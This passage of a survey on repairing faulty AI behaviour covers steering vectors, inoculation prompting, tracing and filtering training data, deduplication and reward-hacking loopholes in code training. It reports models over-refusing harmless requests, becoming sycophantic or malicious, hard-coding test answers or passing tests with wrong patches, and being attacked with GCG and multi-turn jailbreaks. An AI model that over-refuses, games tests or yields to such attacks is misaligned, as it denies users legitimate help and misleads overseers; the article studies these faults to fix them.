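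OpenAI used the approach in all its GPT-5 models, according to the *GPT-5 System Card*. GPT-5 refused to give figures for the pyrotechnic question but offered a checklist for suppliers and a circuit template without numbers. This answer is safer than o3's but less useful to a hobbyist preparing a firework display.

Two months later, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that GPT-5 in ChatGPT gave more harmful responses than GPT-4o, and argued that safe completion prevented harm less well than refusals had (MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025)). This doesn't directly contradict OpenAI, which had compared GPT-5 with o3. GPT-5 and GPT-4o also differ in much besides their safety training. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes an update on October 3, 2025, that reduced unsatisfactory responses to people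 in distress by 65% to 80%. GPT-5's earlier responses evidently left much to improve, though not necessarily because of safe completion.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that counting refusals and judging the harmfulness of answers can lead to different conclusions about the same models. A test that counts only refusals as successes would mark many safe completions as failures.

### How much of the loss is avoidable

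Most of the reasoning loss seems to come from how developers do the training. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, rewriting the training examples recovered 77% of the loss from direct refusals, 58% of the loss from R1-ACT and 20% of the loss from STAR-1, while keeping the models nearly as safe. They also tried freezing the original weights and training a small set of new ones on the rewritten refusals, at a fifth of the usual learning rate (the size of each correction). That model responded safely 98.7% of the time and scored 59.2% on reasoning, slightly more than before. Together with Fu and colleagues' average loss of 0.4 points, this is evidence against the claim that safety training must damage reasoning. However, the evidence comes mostly from small open models, and the leading companies may already avoid the crudest methods.

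Over-refusal is harder to fix. Training on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones cut it by half, and developers can trace some mistaken refusals to particular datasets, but no method that suppressed most of the harm returned over-refusal to its original level. Some over-refusal is unavoidable because a hobbyist and a bomb-maker can send the same question. Safe completion gives the hobbyist a more useful answer than a refusal, but it still withholds the numbers.

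## The same correction applied during training and at inference

Comparing steering vectors applied during training and at inference can reveal more about when it is best to correct a model than comparing refusal training with output filters, which differ in many other ways. A developer can subtract a vector for an unwanted trait each time the finished model answers, which is a symptom patch. Or the developer can add the same vector while the model trains and then discard it, which is called preventative steering.

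### How to compute a steering vector

Suppose a developer wants a vector for sycophancy. The method behind Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) starts with 20 questions and five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair tells the model to flatter the user, and the other does not. Another model scores the answers, and the developer keeps those that turned out as intended. The vector for each layer is then a simple difference:

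v = average activation in the sycophantic answers − average activation in the other answers

Both sets contain answers to the same questions, so most of what they share cancels out. The developer steers the model by replacing a layer's activations h with h + εv. The coefficient ε controls the strength of the steering, and a negative value subtracts the trait.

### Why adding a trait can keep it out of the weights

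Suppose our pharmacy fine-tunes its chatbot on conversations in which the assistant agrees with whatever the patient believes. To fit these examples, the activations have to move, say, three units along the sycophancy direction, and training normally moves them by changing the weights. If the developer adds a vector that moves the activations two units during training, the weight changes only have to make up the remaining one. When the developer removes the vector after training, the chatbot is one unit more sycophantic than before, instead of three. If the vector moves the activations five units, training changes the weights to move them two units back.

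Anthropic compares this to a vaccine. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanation by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on malicious answers. It measured whether each training example pushed the activations towards or away from the "evil" vector, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average push was 0.0122 without steering and −0.0214 with it, so steering reversed the push.

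They also derived how this push relates to the training loss L, which measures how badly the model predicts the training answers:

dL/dε = Σₜ ⟨∂L/∂hₜ, v⟩

The sum covers every token t. The loss is lowest where the total push along v is zero, because there the vector supplies about as much of the trait as fitting the data requires. In the experiment, this happened at a coefficient of about 0.75. With a larger coefficient, training shifts the model in the opposite direction to the vector, and the protection keeps improving. On a scale from 0 to 100, the trained model's score for evil was 91.7 without steering, 63.3 at a coefficient of 1, 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9.

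The reversed push only partly explains why preventative steering works. When Grant and colleagues deleted the component of the push along the vector, the method still worked, though less well.

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's researchers tested both uses of the vectors on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, focusing on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). They built training sets that induced these traits, sometimes unexpectedly. One set contained only wrong answers to mathematics problems, yet training on it increased all three traits in a model.

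Subtracting the vector from the finished model reduced the trait but could lower the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Adding the vector during training limited the trait with "little-to-no degradation" on the same test.

One reader disputed the second claim, saying that a coefficient of 1.0 cut the evil score from about 90% to 50% but also cut MMLU from about 58% to 50%. The reader didn't specify the model or say whether the figures came from the chart for preventative steering or the adjacent one for subtraction. Later work suggests they came from the subtraction chart. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested preventative steering at 13 strengths on the same Llama model. MMLU scores were between 58.0% and 62.9%, which fits the reader's starting point, but they varied by no more than 2.1 points as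 the strength changed. This isn't conclusive, because the paper didn't test the evil vector. If the reader did use the wrong chart, the loss is real, but it was caused by the patch, subtraction, and not by preventative steering.

The researchers came closest to answering this objection when someone else asked whether preventative steering would harm a model trained on good data. They had trained a model on correct medical answers while steering with the evil vector at a coefficient of 3.0. It scored 72.3 on MMLU, compared with 68.8 for a model trained without steering and 72.4 for the original model. This result is reassuring about training on good data but doesn't address the objection, which was about bad data.

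### A comparison at equal suppression

The follow-up experiment is more informative because the researchers adjusted both methods until they suppressed the trait equally. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts about events after its original training. The facts were useful, but learning them made the model hallucinate more. The model has little way to tell a new fact from an invented one, so it may learn to assert things it is uncertain about as well as the facts themselves.

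| Treatment | Hallucination score, 0 to 100 | New facts answered correctly | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | About 20 | About 6% | Starting level |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Higher | 93% | Not much changed |
| Vector subtracted afterwards, coefficient 2.0 | About 20 | 37% | Substantially lower |
| Vector added during training, coefficient 1.25 | About 20 | 79% | Preserved |

Both treatments returned hallucination to its original level. The patch lost 56 percentage points of the new knowledge, and preventative steering lost 14. The result covers one small model and one trait, but few comparisons of a patch and a repair are this clean.

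MMLU alone isn't enough to measure the capability lost to preventative steering. The model showed no loss on MMLU, but it learned about a seventh fewer of the new facts than it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

Preventative steering doesn't always suppress a trait so well. Tang and colleagues steered one layer instead of all of them, and at their strongest setting the Llama model still scored 94.6% for hallucination. A treatment that changes so little is unlikely to lower MMLU. They couldn't compare preventative steering fairly with subtraction because they subtracted the vectors from the original models, which hadn't acquired the traits.

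Tang and colleagues did find a side effect that neither MMLU nor a test of the trait would have revealed. Training on the hallucination data had made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct comply with 72.3% of harmful requests on a standard test, and preventative steering reduced this to 4.4%. Much of the reduction may come from undoing damage caused by the data. But they didn't measure refusals of harmless requests, so the model may have become more cautious in general.

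### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting does something similar with words. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then removes it after training. For example, the pharmacy could add "Agree with the patient even when they are wrong" to each of its sycophantic conversations. Because the instruction already prompts the flattery, training puts less pressure on the model to flatter people who haven't asked for it.

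Two teams published the method in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written entirely in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model on programs written to pass one visible test and fail others. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote more correct programs than it had before training, even though every program in the training data was incorrect. It presumably still learned from those programs how to follow instructions and write valid code.

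The prompt's wording matters a great deal. In a test on sycophancy, a prompt telling the model to behave as if the user's solution was right became much less effective when "Behave" was replaced with "Respond". The developer also has to know which behaviour to ask for. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested the method on data that secretly passed on a preference for a particular animal. Prompts that identified the preference precisely gave one of the best trade-offs with capability, but vaguer ones failed to suppress it.

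### Prompts and vectors compared

Grant and colleagues trained a model on malicious answers written in capital letters, treating the capitals as a harmless trait that the model should learn. To compare the two methods at a similar loss of that trait, they set the strength of each so that about half of the capitalisation survived.

| Training | Answers in capitals | Evil score |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 99.4% | 91.9 |
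| Inoculation prompting | 54.8% | 31.5 |
| Preventative steering | 50.8% | 37.5 |

On this test, the two methods worked about equally well. Stronger versions of either nearly eliminated the malice, but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals. The same effect could stop a model from learning a useful skill. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites an experiment in which inoculating a model against playfulness also prevented it from learning empathy.

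However, the methods seem to work differently. The inoculation prompts made the malicious answers easier to predict, lowering the loss from 3.70 to 3.36, as expected if the prompt explains the behaviour, while the steering vector raised it to 3.97. Steering was also much better at removing malice that a model already had. In a model that earlier training had made malicious, further training on the same kind of data left the evil score 61 points lower with steering than without it, but only 0.7 points lower with inoculation. Grant and colleagues picked at random from three inoculation prompts, which worked less well than a single fixed prompt, but even a fixed prompt removed far less malice than steering did.

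*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison, using nine pairs of wanted and unwanted traits. Neither method was better overall, and methods that suppressed more of the unwanted trait often kept less of the wanted one. Inoculation prompting did badly in the three cases where a prompt couldn't produce the unwanted behaviour, for instance because the model refused to write hate speech. Preventative steering worked in two of those cases.

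Their own method replaces the prompt or vector with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They train the adapter to produce the unwanted trait, attach it during the main training and then remove it. The simplest version strongly suppressed unwanted traits, including in the three hard cases, but preserved wanted traits less well than prompting or steering. The margins of error were too wide to say how much adapters improve on the older methods.

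### Steering a few attention heads

Researchers have also made the patch less damaging. Developers usually steer the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. The stream carries facts, grammar and much else as well as personality, so changing it can disturb all of them.

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found that personality enters that total mainly through three of the model's several hundred attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. Disabling the most influential heads weakened requested personas but left the MMLU score and the coherence of the answers intact.

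They then steered only those three heads. For each location, they calculated how well they could control a trait while keeping coherence at 80 or more out of 100. Steering the heads worked best in 11 of 12 comparisons on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 9 of 12 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For stopping Llama from joking, it scored 100.0, compared with 40.7 for the usual method. In two larger models, the relevant heads were spread over several layers, so they may be harder to isolate.

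Izawa and colleagues also found that MMLU can miss severe damage. When they steered a single layer, MMLU moved by less than half a point for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths that ruined the model's writing. When they added too much humour, advice on recycling turned into a long string of "like", and its coherence score dropped to 2.2. A multiple-choice test needs only one letter per answer, so a model can pass it and still be unable to write a paragraph. Preventative steering also does well on coherence, which Tang and colleagues found stayed level or rose slightly.

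Other refinements change which vector the developer uses, or when. *Playing Devil's Advocate* reports that steering two models towards sceptical personas reduced sycophancy. Unlike the standard sycophancy vector, this did not make the models less accurate when the user was right. *FineSteer* (2026) describes a method that first checks whether a question needs steering. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures how far the activations point towards the model's normal assistant persona, and adjusts them only if they fall below a set level.

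### Timing or crude steering?

The patch was applied crudely, which probably explains part of the gap between it and preventative steering. The new-facts experiment subtracted the vector from every layer for every question, and MMLU scores fell substantially. Izawa and colleagues steered only one layer and usually saw almost no change in MMLU. The exception was hallucination, which is also the trait studied in the new-facts experiment.

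But preventative steering also acted on every layer in that experiment, and it did much less harm. A more precise patch can reduce the advantage of steering during training but not remove it, because the weights can adjust to the vector throughout training and the finished model then runs without it. A patch applied at inference disturbs activations in a model that was never trained with that disturbance.

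Some of the facts may have been lost for a different reason. If the hallucination vector partly represents a tendency to state things the model has low confidence in, subtracting it will also make the model less likely to state facts it has only just learned. Steering fewer heads wouldn't help with that, because the problem would be what the vector represents.

A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by steering only the relevant heads in the model that learned the 1,000 facts until its hallucination score returned to 20, then counting the facts it still got right. Izawa and colleagues' results don't settle this, because their experiments suppressed personas requested by a system prompt, not traits learned from bad data.

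### Is preventative steering a root-cause fix?

Preventative steering, when it works fully, passes the removal test, because the developer has already removed the vector and the trait doesn't return. It also passes the retraining test as long as the developer uses the vector again. But it resembles a patch in that it leaves the bad data in place, so another developer who trained on the same data without the vector would get the trait back.

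The data and the way the model learns from them together produce the trait, and preventative steering changes how the model learns. It therefore seems fair to call it a root-cause fix for the trait that the vector represents, but only to the extent that it keeps the trait out of the weights. The case for calling inoculation prompting a root-cause fix is weaker, because *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that some inoculated models still misbehave when a harmless prompt resembles the one used in training.

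Neither method corrects faults it wasn't aimed at. Tan and colleagues used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training models on insecure code. This largely stopped the models from becoming malicious in general, but they still wrote insecure code. Similarly, if a pharmacy trained its chatbot on outdated leaflets, it might use a vector to keep the chatbot from becoming careless about facts, but the chatbot would still learn the leaflets' outdated claim that captopril and ibuprofen are safe to combine. To prevent that, the pharmacy would have to correct or remove the leaflets.

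## Repairing faulty training data

Before developers can correct faulty training data, they have to discover that the data is causing the problem. A model's fine-tuning data may contain a million examples from dozens of sources, and a wrong answer about a drug such as captopril doesn't show which examples led to it.

### From a bad answer to the examples behind it

Sometimes a word search is enough to find the faulty data. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) examines Tülu 3, an open model that the research institute Ai2 built by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on publicly available data. The model refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13. A search of the fine-tuning data for the phone's name found several examples in which the assistant declined to give the phone's technical details. These examples were presumably meant to teach the model not to reveal confidential information, but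 it learned to refuse questions about the phone.

A word search doesn't help if the trigger is a style or a format. Developers then need a way to compare the bad answer with every training example, and the two methods below do this with written descriptions and with gradients. Either way, a match is only a correlation. To test it, the developer changes the suspect examples, trains again and counts how often the behaviour appears. Training minimises a sum over all examples,

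L = Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ

where ℓᵢ measures how badly the model predicts example i, and the weight wᵢ is normally 1. Removing an example sets its weight to 0, repeating it sets the weight to 2, and reweighting can use any value. Adding new examples adds terms to the sum. If the behaviour becomes rarer when the suspects count for less, and doesn't when the developer removes equally many examples at random, the suspects helped to cause it. This is the retraining test that OpenAI's account of its goblins lacked.

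### A model that rejects correct sums

When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Murray and colleagues found that it rejected most sums of small numbers in this way. Its answers also depended on the wording. In 20 attempts at each question, it always answered "No" to "Is 2+5=7?" but never to "Isn't 2+5=7?" or "Is two+five=seven?"

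They attribute such failures to the way companies assemble fine-tuning data. Each chunk of data is meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or correcting a user's mistake. But the requests in a chunk also tend to share accidental features, such as a turn of phrase, and the model can learn to produce the behaviour whenever it sees those features. Haiku probably learned to contradict people who ask a certain kind of question. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this, because the company's training data isn't public.

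The researchers built a search program to find more cases. One model writes prompts that combine randomly chosen features, another scores the answers for a particular fault, and the next round favours the features that scored highest. Each search ended with 75 prompts. In searches for unwarranted contradictions, 52% of the prompts produced one from Haiku 4.5, compared with 9% from Claude Opus 4.5. In searches for wrongful refusals, all 75 prompts produced one from four of the six commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, refused to write an ordinary function called "purchaseVoucher", apparently because of the financial vocabulary. These percentages measure how easily a deliberate search finds faults, which ordinary users would meet far less often.

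With Tülu 3, the researchers could go on to examine the training data. They had a language model write ten short descriptions of every request in the training set and ten of every response, then sorted the request descriptions into 25,000 groups. Given a bad answer, their tool picks out the features that make it bad, finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training responses, and counts the kinds of request those responses answered. When Tülu 3 wrote unwanted code, for instance, 831 of the 1,000 matches came from responses to requests in very formal language.

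| What Tülu 3 does | Likely source in the training data |
|---|---|
| Writes code nobody wanted when a question contains words like "elucidate" | "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, 85% of them in one coding dataset |
| Claims that Ai2 made other companies' models | 220 examples that teach the model who made it |
| Invents the output of a mathematics program it can't run | A dataset in which 65% of the answers use that program |
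| Answers a simple question with a short story | Examples that do the same, such as a tale in reply to a parent's question about reading |
| Denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod | About 250 examples that correct false claims about inventions |

The last case got the most thorough test. The 250 examples ask questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answer always denies the premise. A model could therefore get them all right from the form of the question alone. If the data also contained 250 questions that named the right inventor, that shortcut would work only half the time, and the model would have to use what it knows about inventors such as Watt and Franklin.

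Murray and colleagues trained models with different numbers of both kinds of example. Removing the false inventions or adding true ones made the models reject fewer true inventions. Every version still rejected more than 90% of false claims, so the models kept the skill the examples were meant to teach. The 250 examples belong to a dataset of about 11,000 that teaches the model to push back against users. Leaving out the whole dataset also lowered the rate of wrongful denials, but it might have made the model more sycophantic, which the researchers didn't measure.

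In a second test, they edited examples instead of deleting them. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appears in over 100,000 of its training examples. Models trained on the same solutions without the phrase never used it, while those trained on a mixture of edited and unedited solutions sometimes did, depending on the proportions.

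### What the faults do to test scores

Some of these habits make the model less accurate. The dataset behind the invented program output uses LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics data. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary test questions without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used the program 50% more often and got fewer answers right. They also formatted 1,500 logic questions like a data-extraction task that has one-word answers in the training data. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%, while Qwen2-7B, which was trained on other data, barely changed.

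Removing those habits should recover the lost accuracy, which is an advantage of a repair over a filter. But the researchers published no benchmark scores for repaired models, so this gain is inferred from the original loss.

A system prompt can hide many of these faults. When the researchers put Anthropic's published system prompts before the questions, Claude failed much less often, though it still failed sometimes. Almost any preceding text had this effect on Tülu 3, even examples of the fault itself. A developer who tests a model only inside a finished app could easily miss the problem, and a customer who uses the model without a system prompt would run into it.

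Later training doesn't reliably remove the faults either. Reinforcement learning strengthened some of Tülu 3's habits and weakened others, and the researchers couldn't predict which. The largest version, with 405 billion parameters, had the habits too. Their repairs covered only fine-tuning, so later stages might still change a repaired model.

### Tracing lost safety through gradients

When fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's safety training, the examples responsible look like all the others, so they can't be found by searching for an odd phrase. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) therefore compare the examples by their effects on the model.

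The gradient gᵢ of an example is the list of changes to the weights that would most increase the model's error on it. A small training step on the example moves the weights in the opposite direction, by −ηgᵢ, where η is the size of the step. If gᵤ is the gradient of some unsafe answer, the model's error on that answer changes by about

−η (gᵢ · gᵤ)

When gᵢ · gᵤ is large and positive, learning the harmless example also makes the unsafe answer more likely. Computing full gradients for a million examples would take too long, so Reddy and colleagues compute gradients for only the last four blocks of layers in a small model and store them in compressed form. Processing all 939,343 of Tülu 3's fine-tuning examples took about an hour on eight specialised chips.

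They first tried the method on models that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. If the method works, the insecure programs' gradients should be closer than those of matching secure programs to the gradients of the models' malicious answers. In randomly chosen pairs of one insecure and one secure program, the insecure program had the closer gradient 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model. Guessing would give 50%.

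For the main experiment, they scored every Tülu 3 example against 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset and removed the 20% that matched them best. They trained four models on the remaining examples and attacked them with GCG, a method that adds a computer-optimised string of characters to a harmful request. For comparison, they instead removed 20% at random, 20% chosen by a language-model judge that rated how unsafe each example looked, or 20% chosen by an earlier gradient method. The last column shows the average score over the four models and six tests of knowledge, instruction following, mathematics, coding and medicine.

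| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B, successful attacks | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Average ability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tülu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% | 32.8 |
| 20% removed at random | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% | 33.6 |
| 20% removed by the judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% | 34.0 |
| 20% removed by the earlier gradient method | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% | 33.4 |
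| 20% removed by the new gradient method | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% | 34.2 |

The new method did best on all four models. Reddy and colleagues report a reduction of "up to 22%" for the three smaller ones, which is a relative figure, since 37.0 is 22% less than 47.7. A more elaborate attack, which approaches the harmful subject over several innocent-looking messages, still worked 36–43% of the time, down from 42–47%. So the filter removed at most part of the cause.

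Nearly all of the rise in ability comes from the Qwen model, whose scores after training on the full data varied widely between runs, so the rise is less impressive than it looks. Without Qwen, the averages in every row except that of the earlier gradient method are within 0.3 points of each other. Even removing data at random did not reduce ability, so Tülu 3 apparently contains far more data than these models need. The gradient method's advantage is that it chooses better which data to remove.

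Over-refusal hardly changed, moving by between −3.8 and +1.6 percentage points on a test of harmless requests that look harmful. Refusal training usually increases over-refusal, so this is an advantage, although the models' rates were already very high, at 50% to 71%.

The judge did worse because it looked for text that seemed unsafe, and Tülu 3 contains little of that. On Llama 3.2 1B, using the judge to remove 10% of the data cut the attack success rate to 35.0%, but removing 40% raised it to 43.0%, above the starting point. The gradient method's rate rose later, returning to 39.0% when 40% of the data was removed. Both methods had probably begun to delete examples that made the model safer. Even at 20% removal, the gradient method deleted 39% of a dataset that contains refusals of harmful requests.

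Nobody knows exactly why the removed examples did damage. They contained failed attempts to run a program, or arithmetic word problems, more often than the rest of their datasets did. Reddy and colleagues suggest that short, direct answers may teach a model to comply immediately, but they call these patterns suggestive and haven't tested them by removing one kind of example at a time.

### Removing duplicates

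The best evidence that repairing training data can both reduce an undesired behaviour and improve the model concerns copying. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, which can expose private information or infringe copyright. They are much more likely to do this when a passage appears many times in the data.

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found a 61-word sentence advertising wedding designs more than 60,000 times in C4, a collection of web text. They made two cleaned versions of C4, removing repeated strings of at least 50 tokens from one and near-duplicate pages from the other. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version of C4 and had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt.

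After one pass through the data, 1.9% of the original model's output was copied passages, compared with 0.14% and 0.19% for the two models trained on cleaned data. After two passes the reduction was smaller, sixfold to ninefold. The models trained on cleaned data predicted new text at least as well as the original, and sometimes better, despite training on less text. Lee and colleagues did not test for drawbacks, but noted that cleaning could weaken a model's ability to answer factual questions from memory, which depends on memorisation, and could remove the credit to an author when a repeated passage contains it.

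*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed that models trained on deduplicated data memorise less, though they still memorise some text, probably because deduplication missed near-copies of it. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) tried to forecast which passages a model would memorise. On a heavily duplicated set of chat conversations, counting a passage's copies forecast memorisation much better than measuring how hard the passage was to predict.

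In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) give better evidence of how much repetition can hurt. They spent 90% of each training run on fresh documents and 10% on repeats, and varied only how many times each repeated document appeared. If the repeats taught the model nothing, they should waste about 10% of the computing. In the worst case, at around 155 copies of each document, the waste was about a third: a model with 344 million parameters did only as well as one trained without repeats on 67% of the computing. Fewer copies of a larger set did less damage, and so did more copies of a smaller set. The researchers think the model memorises the repeated part at the expense of its general grasp of language. They estimated the loss from a curve fitted to six small models, so the exact figure may not hold for larger ones.

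However, removing as many duplicates as possible is no longer good advice. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a collection built from many snapshots of the web. Removing duplicates within each snapshot worked well, but every attempt to also remove them across snapshots made the models worse. *FineWeb2* (2025) suggests a likely reason. Pages that nobody has copied include a lot of junk, and deleting copies of everything else gives that junk more weight. Putting back extra copies of the better documents improved the models. Keeping every copy doesn't work either. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025), heavily copied documents tended to be better, but training on a set that kept many of their copies gave the worst results.

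*Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several policies on a collection of educational web pages, giving each model the same amount of training.

| What the developers removed | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.89 |
| Near-identical pages | 51.51 |
| Those pages, and all but one copy of each repeated passage | 52.14 |
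| Those pages, and most copies of long or very common passages | 52.90 |

Removing whole duplicate pages shrank the collection by 84% without improving the models. They trained on only about 5% of the original collection, so a page with six copies would have appeared 0.3 times on average, and there was probably little repetition to remove. Removing menus, copyright notices and other boilerplate did help, because they are so common that they recur even in a small sample. The gain was larger on web pages containing code, where the average of five tests rose from 37.98 to 41.40. Wang and colleagues didn't measure copying, so their results don't show whether keeping several copies of a passage loses some of the protection against copying that Lee and colleagues found.

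### Filtering and reweighting DALL-E 2's images

OpenAI had a similar success with pictures. Early versions of DALL-E 2 sometimes reproduced a training image. OpenAI prompted the model with 50,000 captions from the training data and found a few hundred such copies, nearly all of them simple graphics with many near-duplicates. These might show the same clock at different times, for example. Removing near-duplicates deleted almost a quarter of the data, and OpenAI worried that the model would no longer learn to tell the time. But people slightly preferred the new model's pictures, and when OpenAI repeated the search, it found no copies.

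OpenAI also trained classifiers to find violent and sexual images in the training data, and removed everything they flagged, so that the model wouldn't learn to make such images. It tuned the classifiers to miss as few as possible, reasoning that a model can learn more later but can't easily forget. They removed about 5% of the data, and most of those images broke no rule. As a side effect, the filters removed more pictures of women than of men. The word "woman" became 14% rarer in the captions and "man" only 6% rarer. When asked for "a ceo", a model trained on the filtered images drew men almost exclusively, an even stronger bias than without the filters.

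OpenAI corrected this by giving more weight to the kinds of image that the filters had thinned out. Suppose a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. To do this without listing every category, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image x came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and gave each image the weight

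w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered collection gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values, and the model's pictures again became more like those of the unfiltered model.

The reweighting could only undo the filters' effects, so OpenAI still needed to add words to prompts. Reweighting also cannot restore a kind of picture that a filter has removed completely. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that, for the next model, the company loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones for the worst material. This gave it more training data and reduced the bias against women. It also left more work for the patches, because an early version of DALL-E 3 could still produce sexual images, and OpenAI relied partly on blocklists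 and output classifiers to stop them.

### When data repair is cheap

Repairing training data reduces a model's capability only slightly if the developer can identify the faulty examples and the model didn't need them for anything else. Both conditions are easier to meet when the faulty examples are few. For example, the 250 questions about inventions make up less than 0.03% of Tülu 3's data, and the model learned little from them because it could already recognise a false claim.

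The share of data deleted matters less than whether the remaining data covers the same material. OpenAI could delete a quarter of its images because the remaining ones were so similar to those it removed, and Reddy and colleagues could delete a fifth of Tülu 3 because the models had plenty of other examples to learn from. Losing a fifth of a small dataset on a specialised subject might do serious damage.

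Repairing training data reduces capability more when the faulty data is poorly identified. Most of the pictures that OpenAI's explicit-image filters discarded were harmless, much as most of the requests blocked by an imprecise output filter are harmless. The data filters' mistakes were also harder to notice, because users can complain about a blocked request, but nobody noticed the missing pictures of women until OpenAI compared two trained models and counted words in the captions.

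When an example teaches something useful along with the fault, a developer can often keep the useful part. Murray and colleagues removed a stock phrase from the mathematics solutions and kept the mathematics, and they balanced the false inventions with true ones. A developer can't do this if the useful knowledge itself makes the data dangerous.

The pharmacy's leaflets are a fairly easy case. There are probably only a few hundred, and their dates show which are outdated. But a leaflet that is wrong about ibuprofen may still be right about doses and storage, so the pharmacy should correct the wrong sentence and keep the rest.

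## Repairing rewards and training environments

A fault in reinforcement learning usually lies in the reward or in the training environment, which consists of the task, the files and tools the model can use, and the program that grades the result. A developer can't fix such a fault by correcting a document, the way the pharmacy could with its leaflets.

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. It ought to be the most favourable case for root-cause fixes, because the flaw that lets a model cheat also stops it from learning the task. A model that can pass a programming task by faking the answer practises faking instead of programming, so closing the loophole should make it both more trustworthy and more skilled. Inoculation prompting may keep the cheating from becoming a habit, but it leaves the loophole open, so the model still learns very little from the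 task.

### Three tests and four programs

Suppose the task is to write a function that gives the number of days in February for any year, and the tests check only 2023, 2024 and 2025. The model makes four attempts. Many training methods compare each attempt with the others in its group by calculating

A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If A is positive, training makes that program more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. The table shows A under the original tests and after the developer adds 2028 and 2100.

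| Program | A, three tests | A, five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Returns 29 for 2024 and 28 for everything else | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| Returns 29 for every fourth year | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| Uses the full rule, under which 2100 is not a leap year | +0.58 | +1.73 |
| Always returns 28 | −1.73 | −0.58 |

With three tests, training reinforces the hard-coded answer and the correct program equally. If the model later hard-codes the answer in all four attempts, every attempt earns the same reward of 1, so the model learns nothing more from the task. Adding the two extra tests removes the reward for hard-coding and also trains the model to apply the century rule, which the second program, though an honest attempt, had missed.

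The extra tests help only if the model sometimes writes the correct program, because if all four attempts fail, they again receive equal rewards and the model learns nothing from them. A model that can read the new tests could also hard-code the answers for 2028 and 2100, so developers hide the tests or vary them. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, describes changing the values in public tests so that memorised outputs no longer pass.

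Real models write programs like the first one. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 873 bug fixes from the data used to train an open coding model. Each was included because it passed its task's tests, but an AI reviewer judged 60 (6.9%) to be wrong. One of these checked for the random numbers that the tests used and returned the answers from a built-in table.

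Rajan also had models attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference solution on 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. Tests strict enough for one model may therefore be too weak for its successor.

### Training with better tests

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how better tests affect a model's ability. They checked 17,861 bug-fixing tasks and found that on 5,351 (30%), a plausible but wrong fix earned full reward. They strengthened the tests for most of these, ensuring that the reference solution still passed and that each new check followed from the bug report or the software's established behaviour. They then trained two copies of Qwen3.5-4B on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the old tests and one with the new.

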